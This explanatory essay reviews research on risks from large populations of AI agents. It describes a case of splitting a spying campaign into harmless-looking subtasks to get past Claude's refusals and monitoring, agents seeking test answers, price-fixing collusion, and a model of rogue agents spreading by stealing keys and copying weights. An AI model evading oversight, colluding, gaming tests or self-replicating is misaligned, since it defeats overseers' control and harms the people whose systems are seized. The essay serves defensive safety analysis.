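A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. If one agent in 10,000 would try to escape from its test environment, a group of 16 has a 0.16% chance of including such an agent, and a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. But a developer could also find such an agent by testing 10,000 agents one at a time, so rarity is a reason to run more tests, but not necessarily to test agents together.

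Some dangers arise only when agents combine their abilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a small example, in which a forbidden goal requires two abilities and each of two agents has only one, so they can reach the goal only together. Attackers already exploit this. Anderson describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave these to other copies of Claude. This got the work past both Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. But two agents can be enough to do this, so these examples don't show that thousands of agents are more dangerous than ten.

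In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that the number of agents itself matters. They used the naming game, in which pairs of agents score points for choosing the same word. They measured how likely each model was to choose each of two words after every possible sequence of recent exchanges, then used those probabilities to simulate large populations. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. The size beyond which a population always settled on the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with five agents could therefore be misleading about how six would behave, at least for word choices with nothing at stake.

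Larger groups aren't always worse. In the experiments on conformity by De Marzo and colleagues, a group can get stuck on an opinion its members lean against only if the strength of conformity, β, is above 1 and the leaning is weaker than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

This limit is 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3. In some cases, agents with a fixed opinion were enough to tip a group of 50 or more into such a state, even though they made up less than 10% of the population. But for most models in the team's earlier work, β eventually fell as groups grew, so a very large group might be harder to trap than a medium-sized one.

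Groups that form by themselves may also differ from the ones developers test. Anderson expects agents with ambitious goals to seek allies more often, because they are more likely to get stuck working alone. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this idea. The agents mostly looked for one another after getting stuck, but the group's most ambitious goal was to get the answers to its test.

### A population threshold

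In 1932 the ecologists W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now use the term "Allee effect" for cases where members of a population do better because there are more of them. In a strong Allee effect, a population below a certain size dies out, while a larger one grows.

Crawley and Tanaka apply this idea to rogue AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. The agents might steal the keys to paid AI services, install a publicly available model on a hacked machine, copy their own weights to an outside server or recruit agents that are already running. The model divides time into rounds of length τ (tau), the average duration of an attempt. It uses three other quantities:

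- *N* is the number of rogue agents.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of new agents per existing agent after a successful attempt.
- μ (mu) is the share of agents lost in each round, for example because somebody shuts them down.

Suppose first that each agent works alone and succeeds with probability *q*. On average the population gains κ*qN* agents per round and loses μ*N*, so

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ).

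A population of any size grows if *q* is above μ/κ and shrinks if *q* is below it. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, agents have to succeed more than 20% of the time for the population to grow, so 10,000 agents that succeed 10% of the time will dwindle just as ten would.

Now suppose that all the agents collaborate on one attempt per round, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). The equation becomes

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ].

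The success rate needed for growth, *p*_crit, is still μ/κ, but a larger group may now be able to reach it when a smaller one can't. To work out how *p* depends on *N*, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions:

1. Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of paths by *B*, so searching to depth *d* takes work roughly proportional to *B*^*d*.
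2. Going deeper resolves a constant fraction of the remaining failures, at a rate ρ (rho). The chance of failure therefore falls in proportion to e^(−ρ*d*).
3. The agents divide the search without repeating one another's work, so *N* agents do *N* times the work of one. A group must become *B* times larger to search one level deeper.

Let *N*_ref be the size of a group that somebody has tested, and *p*_ref its success rate. A group of *N* agents can search ln(*N*/*N*_ref)/ln *B* levels deeper, which gives

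*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*_ref)(*N*/*N*_ref)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln *B*.

This β is unrelated to the one for conformity. It measures how much collaboration helps, since doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *p*_crit gives the critical population size:

*N*_crit = *N*_ref · [(1 − *p*_ref)/(1 − *p*_crit)]^(1/β).

In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. The fraction in brackets is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and 1.125 raised to the power 1/0.035 is about 28.9. The threshold is therefore 16 × 28.9, or about 463 agents. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the averages per round are:

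| Agents | Chance of success | Agents added | Agents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 463 | 20% | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 221 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 2,816 | 2,000 |

Each agent is equally capable in every row. A laboratory that tested only 16 would see a population that dies out.

The threshold is very sensitive to these numbers. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers it to 86 agents, and halving β raises it to about 13,400. The threshold would fall to about 90 if a new model let 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%, and rise to about 2,170 if they succeeded only 5% of the time. Doubling the share of agents that defenders remove in each round, from 20% to 40%, would have an even larger effect, raising the threshold to about 1.7 million. Finding rogue agents faster might therefore do more good than limiting how many agents a company may run.

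### What the model assumes

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. They state most of their assumptions, and the result may depend on several of them.

The most important assumption is that each success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense if one discovery, such as a flaw in widely used software, lets every agent break into a machine of its own. But a stolen account may have room for only a fixed number of agents, however many helped to steal it. If each success added 100 agents and the other numbers stayed the same, groups of 16 and 1,000 would both settle at about 73 agents, and there would be no takeoff.

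The equation also follows averages, which can hide the effect of luck. In the example, a successful round makes the population 1.8 times as large and a failed one cuts it by a fifth. A population of 1,000 agents with two successes in nine rounds, about the expected number, would shrink to roughly 680. The average still rises because a few lucky populations grow very large. A typical population would need to start with about 7,800 agents to grow, rather than 463.

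Defenders seem likely to notice a large group more often than a small one, or to respond to it more strongly, but a constant loss rate excludes both effects. Going from 463 agents to 1,000 raises the success rate by only about two percentage points, so the larger group would shrink if its loss rate were 23% instead of 20%. The model could allow for this by letting μ rise with *N*, but nobody has measured how quickly it would rise.

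The model also ignores scarcity. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, so computing power may not run out soon. But rogue agents could use only what they stole or bought, and each theft might leave fewer easy targets.

Crawley and Tanaka examine what happens if collaboration works less well. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, the threshold for growth in their example rises to 1,714 agents. If a shared bottleneck limits the whole group, the threshold is 550, but when β is below about 0.026, no group of any size can grow. If crowding makes very large groups less effective, a group grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents.

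*N* should include only agents that take part in the attempt. OpenAI's 10,000 math agents weren't trying to copy themselves, and most of the agents in its cybersecurity test never made contact with one another. Some agents might also report the others, as several did in the DeepMind run.

Finally, the model assumes a fixed mix of agents so that one average can represent them all, so it can't show whether a varied population is safer than one made up of copies. Variety could lower the threshold, because different models are less likely to search the same paths, or raise it, because some might refuse to help. The fixed mix also leaves out the selection that Hendrycks fears, in which the agents best at spreading make up a growing share of the population.

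The available data can't settle these questions. OpenAI's published figures on groups of agents doing cybersecurity work stop at 16 agents, although the company has run 10,000 on mathematics. The figures come from SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI reported results for 1, 4 and 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort, and Crawley and Tanaka fitted values of β between 0.025 and 0.069 to them. If everything else in their example stayed the same, the threshold could be anywhere from about 90 to 1,800 agents. With only three points per curve, many other formulas would fit equally well. The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents can set up more agents, which is what the theory is about.

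### Testing larger groups step by step

Crawley and Tanaka propose two precautions. "Ecological red teaming" means testing, in a controlled environment, whether a group of agents could acquire resources and grow. "Population pacing" means increasing the number of agents gradually while measuring how their abilities change and staying below the estimated threshold. A laboratory would have to repeat this for every new generation of models.

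If the laboratory doubled the group each time, it would need ten steps to go from 16 agents to 10,000. At a week per step, that would add more than two months to a project like the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run. OpenAI changed models partway through that run, which might also have meant restarting the tests. A lasting limit on the number of agents would cause more delay. If a company could run only 463 agents instead of 10,000, and speed depended on the number of agents roughly as it did when agents rebuilt pandoc (λ = 0.4), its work would take about 3.4 times as long.

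Adding agents in small steps is safer but reveals less. In the example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate only from 10% to about 12%. A laboratory would need about 3,300 attempts at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Comparing 16 agents with 463 would take only about 200 attempts at each size, but 463 is already the threshold. A sealed test also couldn't show how many machines agents could take over on the real internet, or how quickly people would shut them down.

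The case for pacing therefore rests mostly on theory and on experiments with harmless tasks, such as those of Flint and colleagues. Gradient Institute recommends a related approach, staged testing that slowly increases the possible harm, and *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models. Nobody has yet shown that such methods can predict a dangerous population size before agents reach it. Even so, testing at intermediate sizes seems clearly better than jumping from 16 agents to 10,000.

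Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants to outlaw large groups. He argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. By the same rough calculation, ten agents would take about 16 times as long as 10,000 agents to do a job. Such a ban would be simpler than estimating a threshold, but a company could evade it by running a thousand groups of ten, unless the law also stopped the groups from sharing results. Ten fast agents may also produce more work than a person can follow.

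### Markets with limits built in

Another approach is to control how agents deal with one another. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare agents to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with all the fish. If nobody penalises the ten, more boats will ignore the next warning. In the same way, training more agents to behave well helps, but someone also has to penalise those that don't.

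*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that can together do what none can do alone. It proposes four layers of safeguards: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. Agents would trade inside a sandbox, an environment with controlled links to the outside world, under identities tied to legal owners. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly surged. A separate control could quarantine any agent that created new agents unusually fast.

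These measures are like institutional alignment with the enforcement spelled out, and several would affect quantities in the threshold model. A sandbox would lower κ by making it harder to obtain outside computers. Quarantine would raise μ, and barriers between parts of the market would lower β by limiting what agents could share. The plan could therefore help even without a precise estimate of the threshold.

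Agents would also have to deposit money before taking on risky work and would lose it if caught misbehaving. If an agent's owner gains *G* from undetected cheating and overseers catch cheats with probability *r*, cheating doesn't pay when the deposit is larger than *G*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is four times the gain if overseers catch 20% of cheats and 19 times if they catch 5%. Deposits that large would keep small firms out of the market and do little to deter a rogue agent that doesn't care about its owner's money.

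Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues explain in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) why isolation is difficult. A completely sealed market would be useless because it couldn't affect anything outside, but every opening lets problems spread. They compare the danger to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs are thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents might provide some insulation, but no single company or government controls how open the whole market is. Competitors would have to agree on limits, which is the same problem they face in slowing down.

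How much these safeguards slow agents down depends on the work. OpenAI's mathematicians needed little from outside, so a sandbox would hardly have slowed them. Agents that buy goods or manage equipment would have to wait whenever a person checked an action. People couldn't check everything. Reading the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes run at one minute each would take one person more than five years without a break.

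Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks, which take time and computing power, could put careful agents at a disadvantage. They hope customers will pay more for certified agents. The market is meant to avoid concentrated power, but enforcing its rules would still require some. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured the central controls, whether people or the agents themselves, could switch off the protections or use them as weapons.

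The evidence for agent markets comes mainly from human institutions, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". In the nearest experiment, a market simulated by Anthropic, agents fixed prices even when they couldn't send messages. Recording every transaction, as the plan requires, would have preserved the evidence, but somebody would still have had to recognise the matching prices as collusion and penalise it.

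### Using different models on purpose

A company could also limit the damage by using several models. If 10,000 agents run on one model, a single web page that makes that model misbehave could affect all of them. If the agents are split equally among five models and the page affects only one, at most 2,000 misbehave at first. With a threshold of 5,000, the misbehaving group could then die out instead of growing. But the benefit disappears if the other models copy the affected one, as they sometimes did in the experiments on cheating, or if the same page affects them all.

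There is no direct evidence that mixing models prevents dangerous growth. Flint and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues studied only populations made up of copies of a single model. But Flint and colleagues found that different models sometimes favoured opposite outcomes. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". A mixed group might therefore be less likely to drift in one direction, but somebody would have to test it.

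If a laboratory's best model is far ahead of the rest, replacing most of its copies with weaker models could slow the work considerably, as the mixed teams in the Google-led study suggest. Using a different model only for the monitors, as Anderson recommends, would slow it much less, because the best model could still do all the work. But the monitors would have to look at what the whole group was doing, because a monitor that checked one agent at a time could miss a task like GTG-1002's, even if it ran on a very different model.
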